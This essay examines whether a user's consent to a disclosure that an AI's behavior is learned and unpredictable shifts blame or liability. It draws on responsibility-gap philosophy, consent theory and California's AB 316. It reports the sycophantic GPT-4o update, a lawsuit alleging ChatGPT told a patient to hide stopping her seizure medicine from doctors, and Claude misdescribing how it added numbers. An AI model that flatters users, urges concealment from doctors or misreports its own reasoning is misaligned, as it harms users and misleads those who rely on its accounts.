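# Can informed user consent shift responsibility for learned AI behavior?

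## Learned behavior, consent and responsibility

Learned behavior is what an AI system does because of its training on data or rewards, without anyone having written a rule for it. Chatbots, assistants that make payments, and the driving software in some cars all show it. The companies that train and release these systems (developers) increasingly tell users that the behavior came from training and that nobody can fully predict it. Many ask users to accept this before they start. Ethics and law may give different answers about whether this disclosure, together with the user's agreement, should change who is to blame or who pays when the system does harm.

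The statement is not new. Less than three months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) described the behavior of the company's models as learned from data, "not programmed explicitly", and compared the process, with some reservations, to training a dog. The comparison may be more apt than OpenAI intended, because courts have long decided who is liable for dog bites even though nobody writes a dog's behavior.

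### How training produces behavior

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for every word that might come next. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, the model predicts the next word in large quantities of text, much of it from the internet. OpenAI gives the example "instead of turning left, she turned ___". If the model gives "right" a probability of 0.30, the training program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have raised that probability, adjusts all the parameters accordingly, and goes on to the next sentence. After billions of sentences, the model has learned grammar, many facts, some ability to reason, and some of the biases in the text.

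A second training phase pushes the model toward the behavior the developer wants. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this phase for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model responds to a prompt several times, reward signals score the responses, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and changing the weights changes how the model behaves.

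No one writes a line telling the model what to answer when a user asks about a dose of medicine, and the developer often does not know how the model arrives at its answers. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude, Anthropic's model, added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation roughly estimated the sum, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. Nobody at Anthropic had chosen the method Claude actually used, and researchers needed special tools to find it.

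Developers can measure how often a model goes wrong without knowing how it works. Anthropic, for example, could give Claude a million sums and count the errors without understanding what caused any of them. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for decades based on its observed effects, without knowing how it worked.

### Stating an intention and guaranteeing it

Specified behavior is what the developer has set out as intended, in code or in a published document. Two such documents are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and published a new version in January 2026. Here, alignment means making learned behavior match what developers and users intend.

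Neither company promises a match. Anthropic asked readers of the constitution to keep in mind a "gap between intention and reality". In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) the company called its own document partly a description and partly a target, usually pitched up to three months ahead of what its models do, and gave four reasons why models in use depart from it:

- Training may lag behind the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision in August 2026 that added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Models already in use do not change because the text does.
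- Training can teach something contrary to the document by accident. OpenAI treats this as a serious bug.
- Training cannot cover every situation that real users will bring.
- A model can give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, and then go astray in a situation unlike those it trained on.

The last two are the hard ones, because a more diligent developer would reduce them but not eliminate them. But when a developer publishes the behavior it is aiming for, outsiders can tell whether a given behavior is a bug or a feature, as OpenAI itself pointed out. They can then judge the developer's failures against its stated intentions, which developers may not always welcome.

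Behavior can be learned to different degrees. A coded limit that blocks every payment above $500 is fully specified, while Claude's way of adding is almost purely learned. Most behavior that could hurt someone lies in between. Developers choose the training text, write the guidelines human reviewers use to rate answers, pick the reward signals and their weights, decide which tests to run and what result is good enough, and set the release date. None of these choices fixes a particular answer, but together they largely determine what kind of answer is likely. A responsibility gap is the alleged situation in which a learning machine does harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Anyone who believes in such a gap has to explain why these choices are not enough to make the developers responsible.

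### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

For example, on April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model underlying ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the aim was to make the model's default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". But the model had learned to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. This learned behavior directly contradicted the Model Spec, which has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic".

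OpenAI tentatively attributed this to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some of the behavior may have come from written instructions rather than learning. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that a well-known hacker had posted what he presented as the update's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. If the text was genuine, someone wrote an instruction for the model to "match the user's vibe".

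OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" before the release, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests and that its pre-launch checks included no test for it. The standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against release, but management approved it because users came back more often. The two accounts differ on whether the company overlooked the problem or knew about it, which matters for blame. In both, people inside the company had doubts, but usage figures outweighed them.

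After the release, users noticed the flattery and filled social media with examples. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day. It called the launch "the wrong call" and accepted responsibility for interpreting user feedback correctly. It did not argue that no one was responsible because the behavior was learned. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that no one could yet fully solve the problem, because training a model not to flatter may only teach it to avoid obvious flattery. That seems a fair point about flattery in general, but it is a weaker excuse for this update, which the company could have held back.

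### Ana, Ben and the box

Consider an imaginary user, Ana, who signs up for an AI assistant that can answer questions, send messages and make payments. She ticks a box under the sentence "this assistant's behavior was learned and may be unpredictable". Over the following year three things go wrong:

- (a) The assistant gives Ana a wrong dose for a medicine, and she takes it and is ill for weeks.
- (b) It pays her savings to a fraudster.
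- (c) While acting for her, it harms her neighbor Ben, who has never used the assistant and agreed to nothing.

The first resembles a real dispute. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), the parents of Bowen Wan have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege, though it has not been proven, that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for Wan to stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors, and that she then died.

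Ana's other troubles are not far-fetched either. The Model Spec lists, among the risks OpenAI wants to reduce, giving wrong medication dosages, following malicious instructions hidden in a website, and producing false and damaging information about a person. These correspond closely to (a), one way (b) could happen, and one way Ben could be harmed. So "unpredictable" is true here in a limited sense. No developer could have told Ana which answer would be wrong or when, but the kinds of harm were foreseeable enough for a developer to publish a list of them.

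### Disclosing, consenting, waiving, indemnifying

What did Ana do when she ticked the box? People tend to run four different acts together at this point.

The developer discloses information by putting it within Ana's reach, whether or not she reads it. For Ana to give informed consent, she must be competent, agree voluntarily and understand what she is agreeing to. Ticking a box is rather weak evidence that she meets these conditions. If she waives her right to sue, she accepts a contract term that gives it up in advance. If she indemnifies the developer, she promises to cover its losses, including whatever it must pay to outsiders such as Ben.

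Any of these can happen without the others. A patient who consents to an operation and its known risks has not waived any claims, and can still sue if the surgeon leaves a clamp inside. Someone who scrolls past forty pages of terms may have signed a waiver without giving informed consent to any risk, though a court might not enforce it. An indemnity doesn't affect Ben's claim against the developer. If a court orders the developer to pay Ben $30,000, the developer still owes him that amount but can then recover it from Ana.

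The sentence beside Ana's box is only a disclosure. It contains no promise not to sue or to pay, so a developer that wants those promises has to write them, typically in the terms behind a link. Without them, the developer could still try assumption of risk, the defense that the injured person knowingly and voluntarily accepted the danger, but that defense would depend heavily on what Ana knew.

### Blame and payment

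Moral responsibility means being open to blame, or owing an explanation or amends, for what happened. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. The two often go together, so it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other.

A bottler may inspect every bottle with all possible care and still sell one that bursts in a customer's hand because of a flaw no inspection could have caught. Under American product law, the bottler generally has to pay, though it is hard to say what anyone there did wrong. The GPT-4o update is the reverse case. If the updated model told a user that a mediocre business plan was brilliant, and the user laughed and closed the window, OpenAI owed that user an explanation, which it gave, but no damages, because there was no loss to compensate.

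Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not depend on any lack of care, as with the bottle. Comparative fault divides the damages among the parties according to their share of the fault. If Ana loses $10,000 through the wrong dose and a court assigns her 20 percent of the fault for ignoring the leaflet in the packet, she recovers $8,000.

Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for harm it causes whether or not it is to blame. So even if Ana's ticking the consent box makes the developer less blameworthy, that doesn't settle whether it should pay less.

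### Generic and specific disclosure

Suppose the sentence beside the box had instead read "in tests it paid the wrong account once in 2,000 payments". That would be a specific disclosure, which states a known failure, its circumstances and its measured frequency. The original sentence is a generic disclosure. It tells Ana that the behavior came from training and may surprise her, but not what may go wrong or how often.

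The specific sentence lets Ana estimate her risk. If the assistant makes ten payments a month, the test error rate holds in ordinary use, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong payment in a year is $1-(1-1/2000)^{120}$, or about 6 percent. She might accept that risk for the electricity bill but not for her savings, or ask to confirm every payment above $100. The generic sentence doesn't help her make these decisions, because it is equally true of an assistant that errs once in 2,000 payments and one that errs once in 20.

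Specific disclosure also has limits. It doesn't help Ben, who reads neither sentence. The figure covers payments, not medicine. It also comes from tests, and a fraudster looking for messages that fool the assistant may succeed far more often than once in 2,000 tries, so the figure could leave Ana too confident about the loss in (b).

Specific disclosure also requires someone to have measured the behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI could not have told users how often the new GPT-4o would flatter them, because it had no launch test for flattery. It did not announce the update in advance, and it later conceded that its release notes had contained too little about the changes. OpenAI then promised to add such a test and to explain known limitations publicly, even for smaller updates.

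## Does learning make the developer less responsible?

Ticking the box lets Ana take responsibility off the developer only if the developer has some to begin with. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the best-known argument that nobody is responsible for what a learned system does. Later writers on the subject usually start from his argument, often to disagree with it.

### Matthias's argument

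In outline it runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation, and so lacks that control.
3. The person operating the machine lacks it too.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible, and there is nobody else.

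The first premise is unproblematic for an ordinary product. The manufacturer gives the operator a manual that describes what the device will do, and control passes to the operator with the manual. Matthias's example is a candle, whose "manual" is common knowledge. Someone who uses a candle in the normal way and burns down his house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

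Learning upsets this arrangement by degrees. A programmer can inspect and correct every line they write, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it from outside. If the network keeps learning after installation, it has to experiment and will make mistakes, and earlier tests may no longer reflect how it behaves. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns the traffic of an office tower and leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Even if the manufacturer can prove that overall waiting time will eventually reach a minimum, it may have had no way to predict or prevent that wait.

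Matthias thought society must either give up learning machines or face a responsibility gap that traditional ideas cannot bridge. He considered the first option unrealistic because tasks such as medical diagnosis and planetary exploration are too complex for simpler programs, and he ended by calling for changes in moral practice and legislation. But he treated blame and liability together for most of the paper. This weakens his legal conclusion, since people can be liable without being to blame. For example, a bottler may have to pay when a bottle bursts, even if it did nothing wrong.

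On Matthias's account, a manual makes the operator responsible because it lets her know what the machine will do. The sentence beside Ana's box amounts to an admission that no such manual exists, so on his view it cannot make her responsible in the developer's place. Matthias did give disclosure some weight. He allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without properly advertising their dangers, and he excused the programmer of a lung cancer diagnosis system provided that people clearly know its limitations beforehand. Both remarks seem to call for specific rather than generic disclosure.

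### Predicting the kind of harm

A dog owner can foresee that the dog might bite without knowing whom or when, and a drug maker may know that one patient in 10,000 will suffer liver damage without knowing which one. That is enough for the owner to decide whether to buy a muzzle and for the drug maker to decide whether to print a warning.

Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote. He wrote that a statistic about how many elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that the statistic doesn't rule out errors, but it isn't clear why responsibility should require a guarantee against them.

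His own cancer example suggests that it doesn't. The designers made the system very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in exchange. Suppose it wrongly reports cancer in 5 percent of healthy patients. The designers can say only that each healthy patient has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm. Among 10,000 healthy patients, if the errors are independent, the expected number of false alarms is 500, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 22$, so the total will almost certainly fall between 430 and 570. The designers know roughly how many people will get a false alarm and chose the setting that produces that number. This looks like a good deal of control, even though they can't predict which patients will be affected.

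A developer with millions of users can know far more about the harm its system will do than any one user can.

Matthias's elevator kept learning while it was in use, whereas OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o before releasing it. OpenAI could therefore test the same model that users would get, although users could still ask it questions that no test had covered.

Matthias's argument still has some force, because how predictable a harm is depends on how broadly one describes it. Any chatbot developer could foresee bad medical advice, but a secret plan for coming off seizure medicine, as alleged in the Wan lawsuit, is much more specific. A defendant has reason to prefer the narrow description and a plaintiff the broad one, and no formula determines which to use. One sensible test is whether the same precautions would guard against both, as checking for dangerous advice about medicines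 would here.

There may also be harms of a kind that nobody had thought of. A developer has a good excuse the first time such a harm occurs, but the excuse is weaker after that because other developers can read about the first incident.

### Choosing to train and release

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates Matthias's worry for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and observes that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. That is true, but people can be responsible for a dog or a truck on ice without having complete control over it.

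Vallor and Vierkant (2024) argue in *Find the Gap* that people often lack knowledge and control even of their own conduct. They cite experiments in which a glimpse of a national flag moved people's votes toward the center and disgusting faces altered moral judgments, though they note that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate. Even if only some of the findings hold up, a strict reading of Matthias's first premise would mean that people aren't responsible for much of their ordinary behavior. Some philosophers accept that result. Those who don't have to loosen the premise, and developers may well be responsible under the looser version.

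Developers do control whether to train a system, what to reward, and when to release it to the public. Vallor and Vierkant describe this as the most obvious reply to Matthias, and credit it to Himmelreich and Johnson, who argue that whoever deploys a "predictably unpredictable" machine could have declined to use it for the task. The usual answer is that declining would also give up the machine's benefits, which grow as it gets safer. Those benefits can make releasing a system the right decision, but the developer may still be responsible for the harm it causes, just as a city may be right to let its ambulances run red lights and still owe compensation to a driver one of them hits.

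Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges the view that a machine's autonomy creates a gap in responsibility. He imagines an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle that she cannot control or precisely predict once it is in use, and who makes no effort to foresee or reduce the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame despite its autonomy. Someone who believes in responsibility gaps must therefore either claim that autonomy excuses even negligence, which Königs finds extremely implausible, or identify conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. Königs thinks nobody has yet identified such conduct.

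The GPT-4o update shows how his test would work. Blame would depend on whether a reasonably careful company would have tested for flattery before launch and acted on its testers' doubts, not on whether the model had learned to flatter. One can judge this from what people at OpenAI knew and did in April 2025, without predicting any particular answer the model gave.

### Whether anything is missing

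Königs does not deny that responsibility gaps exist, but he holds that it is unclear when they arise and that they would do little harm, since careless developers could still be blamed. He adds that a duty to pay may exist even without blame. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree at least partly about what "gap" means. Königs had already remarked that if it means a case where holding someone responsible would be appropriate but nobody is responsible, then his claim is that there are no gaps.

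Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that responsibility gaps exist. Danaher (2022) summarizes the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If the machine's behavior can be traced to a person, that person is responsible. If it can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one. That would be little comfort to Ana after weeks of illness. In that case, Tigard and Matthias agree that nobody is to blame but disagree about whether this is a problem.

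Tigard makes a stronger point, which Vallor and Vierkant report. People already hold one another to account for creatures that act unpredictably and cannot be responsible themselves, such as dogs that bite. Holding someone to account partly means demanding that they do better in future. A developer can meet that demand even if it could not have predicted the incident, for example by retraining the model or adding the missing test.

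Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the debate wrongly treats several problems as one. They distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Roughly, there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the harm to the person who suffered it, nobody who answers for it in public, or nobody who takes care beforehand. These gaps have different causes, some technical and some organizational or legal, and they can occur even with systems that don't learn.

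Learning probably interferes most with explanation, because the developer may be unable to tell Ana why the assistant chose that dose. It interferes much less with taking care beforehand. Because these responsibilities are separate, Ana's agreement could achieve only so much. If she signed away her right to damages, the developer would be no better able to explain the dose.

Danaher welcomes some responsibility gaps. He describes a physician who can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Whichever she chooses, she fails the other, and this may trouble her for years. Letting a machine choose could spare her that burden, provided that nobody then insists on finding another person to bear it. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile. His argument gives little help to a developer whose assistant gets a dose wrong or pays a fraudster, because no conflict of duties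 made those errors unavoidable.

### Responsibility without fixed shares

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that there is an abundance of responsible people rather than a responsibility gap. He begins with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver shrugged this off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him to account for what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not prevent it.

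Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable if she caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. She need not have been at fault or have foreseen the particular accident, so she can be answerable without meeting either of Matthias's conditions.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designed a car's software, which occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tires that grip badly in the wet. On a foggy day, the software's mistake and the tires together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash. He follows the philosopher Zimmerman in rejecting the idea that responsibility is like a pie, in which a larger slice for one person leaves less for the rest.

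If Kiener is right, the idea that consent shifts responsibility is partly mistaken. Ana might become answerable for trusting the assistant with her savings without making the developer any less answerable. Damages, however, are divided between them, because under comparative fault any share a court assigns to Ana reduces what the developer pays. Kiener allows that blame and the strength of the duty to answer may vary with how much each person contributed, so the contrast with damages isn't absolute.

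His view does have a practical cost, which he admits. If every engineer, tester and user is answerable, nobody can question them all, and picking out a few seems arbitrary. (He also thinks people can take responsibility on themselves by declaring it, which bears on what consent does morally.)

Some writers doubt that learning is the source of the difficulty. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces it to older puzzles about collective agency and about harms to which many people contribute, both of which arise in any large organization. Oimann and Tollon (2024) trace part of the dispute to disagreement over whether being responsible comes before the practice of holding people responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective and replaces it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".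 In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) prefer to ask whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. They place any blame indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) is more pessimistic. It turns conditions for accountability, drawn from this literature, into axioms and derives an impossibility theorem for groups of people and AI agents. The theorem is only as convincing as its axioms, and the dispute with Matthias is largely about which conditions to accept. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an agent that keeps operating after its owner has died and one whose owner hides behind anonymous shell companies. These cases are harder to dismiss, but the difficulty in them is finding someone to hold responsible, which would be just as hard if a person had written every line of the agent's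 code.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) correctly says that no proposed solution has won general agreement, but the current disagreement is about developers who took proper care. Königs knew of no promising defense of the view that a machine's autonomy excuses careless developers.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this law, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

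Legislators acted even though the Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *AB 316* (2025), knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defense. Its example of an attempt came from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

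The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted the aim of AB 316 but feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available. The bill then passed the Senate by 38 votes to none, and the governor signed it on October 13, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

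The final text preserves everything the two groups had asked about. If Ana sued in California over the wrong dose, the developer could still use the following:

- **Causation.** It could try to show that something other than the dose made her ill.
- **Foreseeability.** It could argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen this kind of harm. Matthias's point about prediction can come back in here as evidence, though it would be a hard case to make for a developer that had itself listed wrong dosages among the risks.
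- **Comparative fault.** It could point to the leaflet that Ana ignored, or to someone else's carelessness.
- **Any other affirmative defense.** An affirmative defense is a reason for not paying even if what the plaintiff alleges is true. A missed deadline for suing is one example.

A consent defense normally belongs in the last group, so AB 316 does not bar it. The law bars the argument that "the assistant did this, not us". A developer that relies on Ana's agreement can concede that it caused her illness, and perhaps even that it was careless, and still argue that she accepted the risk or gave up the right to sue. That argument does not depend on the machine's autonomy, and a ski resort could make the same one. AB 316 does not strengthen the defense either. A court would still have to decide what Ana knew when she ticked the box and whether any waiver in the terms was enforceable.

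AB 316 also does not create strict liability, so Ana would still have to prove negligence or some other ground for her claim. The European Union's new product rules, by contrast, deal directly with products that develop unexpected behavior.

The California statute also applies to people who use AI. If Ben sued Ana over what the assistant did to him, she could not argue in her defense that it had acted on its own, and she would have no agreement from Ben to rely on.

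## What agreeing to a risk changes morally

If Ana's developer was careless about medicine doses, it bears some responsibility for her illness. It might reply that she agreed to run the risk. Spelled out, that reply has four premises:

1. The developer told Ana that the assistant's behavior was learned and unpredictable.
2. Anyone who hears this and goes ahead consents to the risk.
3. Anyone who consents to a risk has no complaint when the harm comes about.
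4. Once Ana has lost her complaint, the developer no longer bears the responsibility that went with it.

People commonly reason this way about rugby, mountaineering and cheap flights, and they are often right. But each premise holds only under certain conditions, and ticking a consent box rarely meets those conditions.

### What the sentence told Ana

A generic disclosure like the one beside Ana's box leaves her to guess what may go wrong, and she may guess badly. Kiener mentions a case in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, told a ten-year-old girl to touch a penny to a live plug. A parent who had read an accurate warning that such devices can give unexpected answers would probably have imagined a wrong song or a silly fact, and would still have left the device in the child's room.

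Ana may know more than the sentence contains. If she had read in the news about assistants that obey instructions hidden in web pages, and connected her bank account anyway, she knowingly took that risk. But the developer can't assume that its other users read the same article. Ana may also know less, since many people tick such boxes without reading them.

It also matters whether the developer knows more than Ana does. Some of the assistant's failures are still undiscovered, but the developer may have measured others and left them out of the sentence. If its tests show one wrong dose in 5,000 answers and it tells Ana only that the behavior is unpredictable, it is withholding the fact she most needs, which is closer to concealment than to disclosure.

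### Running a risk and consenting to it

A holidaymaker knows that robbers sometimes attack tourists. If she takes sensible precautions and someone mugs her anyway, she isn't responsible for the mugging, as Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) point out in *Responsibility Before Freedom*. She hasn't consented to it either, and her knowledge of the risk doesn't excuse the mugger. William Prosser, an American legal scholar, made a similar point about a pedestrian who carelessly walks into fast traffic. Simons (2002) recounts in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk* that Prosser thought it absurd to say this man consents to drivers' not watching out for him, when he is relying on them to watch.

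A novice skydiver accepts that her parachute may fail, but she assumes that the instructor has checked it. Suppose one parachute in 100,000 fails despite a proper check, and one in 1,000 fails without one. In 100,000 jumps with unchecked parachutes, about 100 would fail, and checking would have prevented 99 of those failures. So if her instructor skipped the check and her parachute fails, there is a 99 percent chance that the failure came from a risk she never agreed to. When she signed the consent form, she accepted only the risk that remains after due care.

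The sentence beside Ana's box works in the same way. Most readers would take it to mean that the assistant may go wrong even though the developer tested it properly, not that the developer skipped the tests to meet a launch date. Ana's tick might therefore cover a wrong dose that good testing would have missed, but it is unlikely to cover one that an ordinary check would have caught.

AI developers don't have a settled routine like parachute packers do, so people will disagree about how much testing is enough. That disagreement is about what the developer should have done, and Ana's tick doesn't resolve it.

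### Risks that nobody knows about

People may be able to consent to a harm that nobody has thought of. When a healthy volunteer takes the first human dose of a new drug, the researchers can't list the side effects, because no one has had any yet. Most people would still accept her consent as valid, as long as she understands the experiment.

She does know quite a lot about how the researchers have limited the risk. She knows that animals received the drug first, that her dose is low, that doctors will watch her and treat her if something goes wrong, and that she can drop out. She doesn't know what the drug might do to her, but the researchers know little more about that than she does. If they had seen liver damage in monkeys and left it out of the consent form, her consent would be worth much less.

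An AI developer could copy much of this. It could tell early users which tests it has and hasn't run, cap payments for the first few months, and explain how to reverse a transaction and who investigates reported problems. Ana would then be in a far better position to accept the risk of unknown failures than she is after reading the word "unpredictable", even though none of these steps would predict a particular failure.

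Suppose a visitor signs a form saying "anything may happen" before a factory tour. Nobody takes the form to cover a guide who pushes visitors into the machinery, although its literal wording does. The form therefore covers only some unstated set of accidents, and the visitor and the factory may have quite different sets in mind.

Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill explain in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007) that people consent to things under a description. Someone who consents to an act described one way has not consented to it under every other true description, or to everything that follows from it. A patient who agrees to a test for anemia hasn't agreed to an HIV test, even if the laboratory could run both on the same tube of blood. Longer consent forms don't solve this problem, because no description is complete and a very long one is harder to understand.

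Manson and O'Neill hold that consent sets aside particular duties that other people already have. A patient who agrees to an operation sets aside the surgeon's duty not to cut her, for that operation only. The surgeon's duties to be competent and honest remain, and the patient's consent makes sense only because they do. If this is right, a person can't consent to everything by signing a statement that "anything may happen", however sincerely they sign it.

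The visitor might still have signed a valid waiver. Simons notes that in American law a health club member can sometimes give up claims over a hazard she has never heard of.

### When consent removes a complaint

The Latin maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, roughly "no wrong is done to a willing person", is central to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's work. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg thought that only wrongful harm to others or wrongful offense could justify a criminal prohibition, and he used the maxim to decide which harms are wrongful. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he wrote that what a person consents to may harm her but cannot wrong her. Morally, her consent makes the other person's act as if it were her own.

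A boxer whose jaw is broken in a match has no grounds for complaint, even though his opponent hit him on purpose, which would be battery in the street. *A New Framework for Understanding Consent in Tort Law* (Simons, 2026) likewise holds that actual consent removes the wrong in such cases. The boxer's consent can cover a serious and deliberate injury because he knows what kind of injury to expect. But he would have good reason to complain if his opponent had taken the padding out of the gloves, because he didn't consent to that.

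Feinberg also required the choice to be voluntary enough. Ignorance, pressure and impaired judgment all make a choice less voluntary. He set a higher standard where the possible harm was more serious or harder to reverse. Quickly ticking a consent box may be enough for restaurant recommendations, but it is much too little for advice on coming off seizure medicine.

Kenneth Simons proposed a more exact test in 1987, which he calls full preference. He designed it for negligence law, but it rests on an idea about when a complaint is fair. Applied to Ana, it compares three options:

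- **Option 1:** no assistant.
- **Option 2:** an assistant whose developer skipped reasonable tests.
- **Option 3:** the same assistant, properly tested.

By signing up, Ana showed that she preferred Option 2 to Option 1. But the developer owed her Option 3, and her signing up doesn't show that she would have turned that down. In Simons's view, she loses her complaint only if she actually preferred Option 2 to Option 3. He gives the example of skating on a badly prepared rink. An ordinary skater who carries on can complain about a fall because they would rather have had good ice, but a member of an extreme sports club who was looking for unusually slippery ice can't.

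Hardly anyone prefers untested software for its own sake. But testing takes time and money, and if it made Option 3 arrive six months later or cost twice as much, some users would sincerely choose Option 2. Simons similarly observes that most baseball spectators in the safer seats prefer an open view and a cheaper ticket to a protective screen.

A developer can find out what its users prefer by offering a tested version and an experimental one side by side, clearly labeled. A user who picks the experimental version shows that she prefers it to the tested one. If there is only one version, a user who ticks the consent box shows only that she would rather have it than nothing.

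Simons defends one other narrow exception, for people who insist on an arrangement that the other side could refuse. His example is a stranded motorist who asks a drunk driver for a lift. A researcher who begs a company for access to a model it has decided to withhold is in a similar position. Ana's case is different because she signed up through the company's ordinary registration page.

He is cautious about making full preference a legal defense, because it is hard to prove what someone would have chosen and courts might stretch a narrow rule into a broad one. He calls the matter "a very close question" and suggests the theory may be most useful for showing what is wrong with broader rules.

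Dorfman (2013), in *Assumption of Risk, After All*, is more sympathetic to the traditional legal doctrine and considers the major objections to it misplaced or overblown. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, one of these objections is that choosing to face a risk someone else created is not the same as releasing that person from liability. This objection seems right, and it is why Ana's consent, even if valid, would not amount to a waiver.

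### Why consent should still count

Adults may take risks with their own bodies and money that other people think foolish, such as climbing mountains or opening restaurants. If agreeing to a risk never made a moral difference, we would be treating adults as children, and their considered choices would have no more moral effect than their accidents.

If developers had to answer for every harm to willing users, they would also release fewer experimental tools, and people with few alternatives might lose out. A blind man who lives alone may badly want an assistant that reads his mail aloud, even if it sometimes misreads a figure. Someone with a rare disease may want a model's opinion because no doctor nearby has seen a case. It would be rather condescending to tell them to wait until the tool is safe enough for everyone else.

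Harm that comes about doesn't show that such a choice was mistaken. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that whether an action is in someone's interest depends on the risks when she decides. A man who flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat has chosen well, even if the plane crashes. Ana's illness likewise doesn't prove that the assistant was a bad bet for her. (The passenger could still complain about a drunk pilot, of course. A good bet and consent to carelessness are different things.)

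Simons (2014) argues in *Exploring the Relationship between Consent, Assumption of Risk, and Victim Negligence* that the case for honoring consent is stronger when, as is typical, both sides benefit from the dealing or one side justifiably relies on the other's agreement. A small trial of an experimental assistant might have both features. The volunteers get early access, the company gets reports of faults, and it would not have opened the trial without people who understood what they were joining. A company that has millions of users tick a consent box also benefits, but it can't justifiably rely on their agreement if it has good reason to think that most of them never read the sentence they agreed to.

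The argument from consent is strongest when a competent adult knew about the measured failures and the safeguards, had a reasonable alternative, chose the experimental tool, and lost her own money through a fault that careful testing would have missed. She then has little ground for complaint against the developer, and a developer could arrange its trials to meet these conditions. The generic sentence beside Ana's box falls far short of them, and Ana cannot consent on Ben's behalf.

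### Responsibility without a complaint

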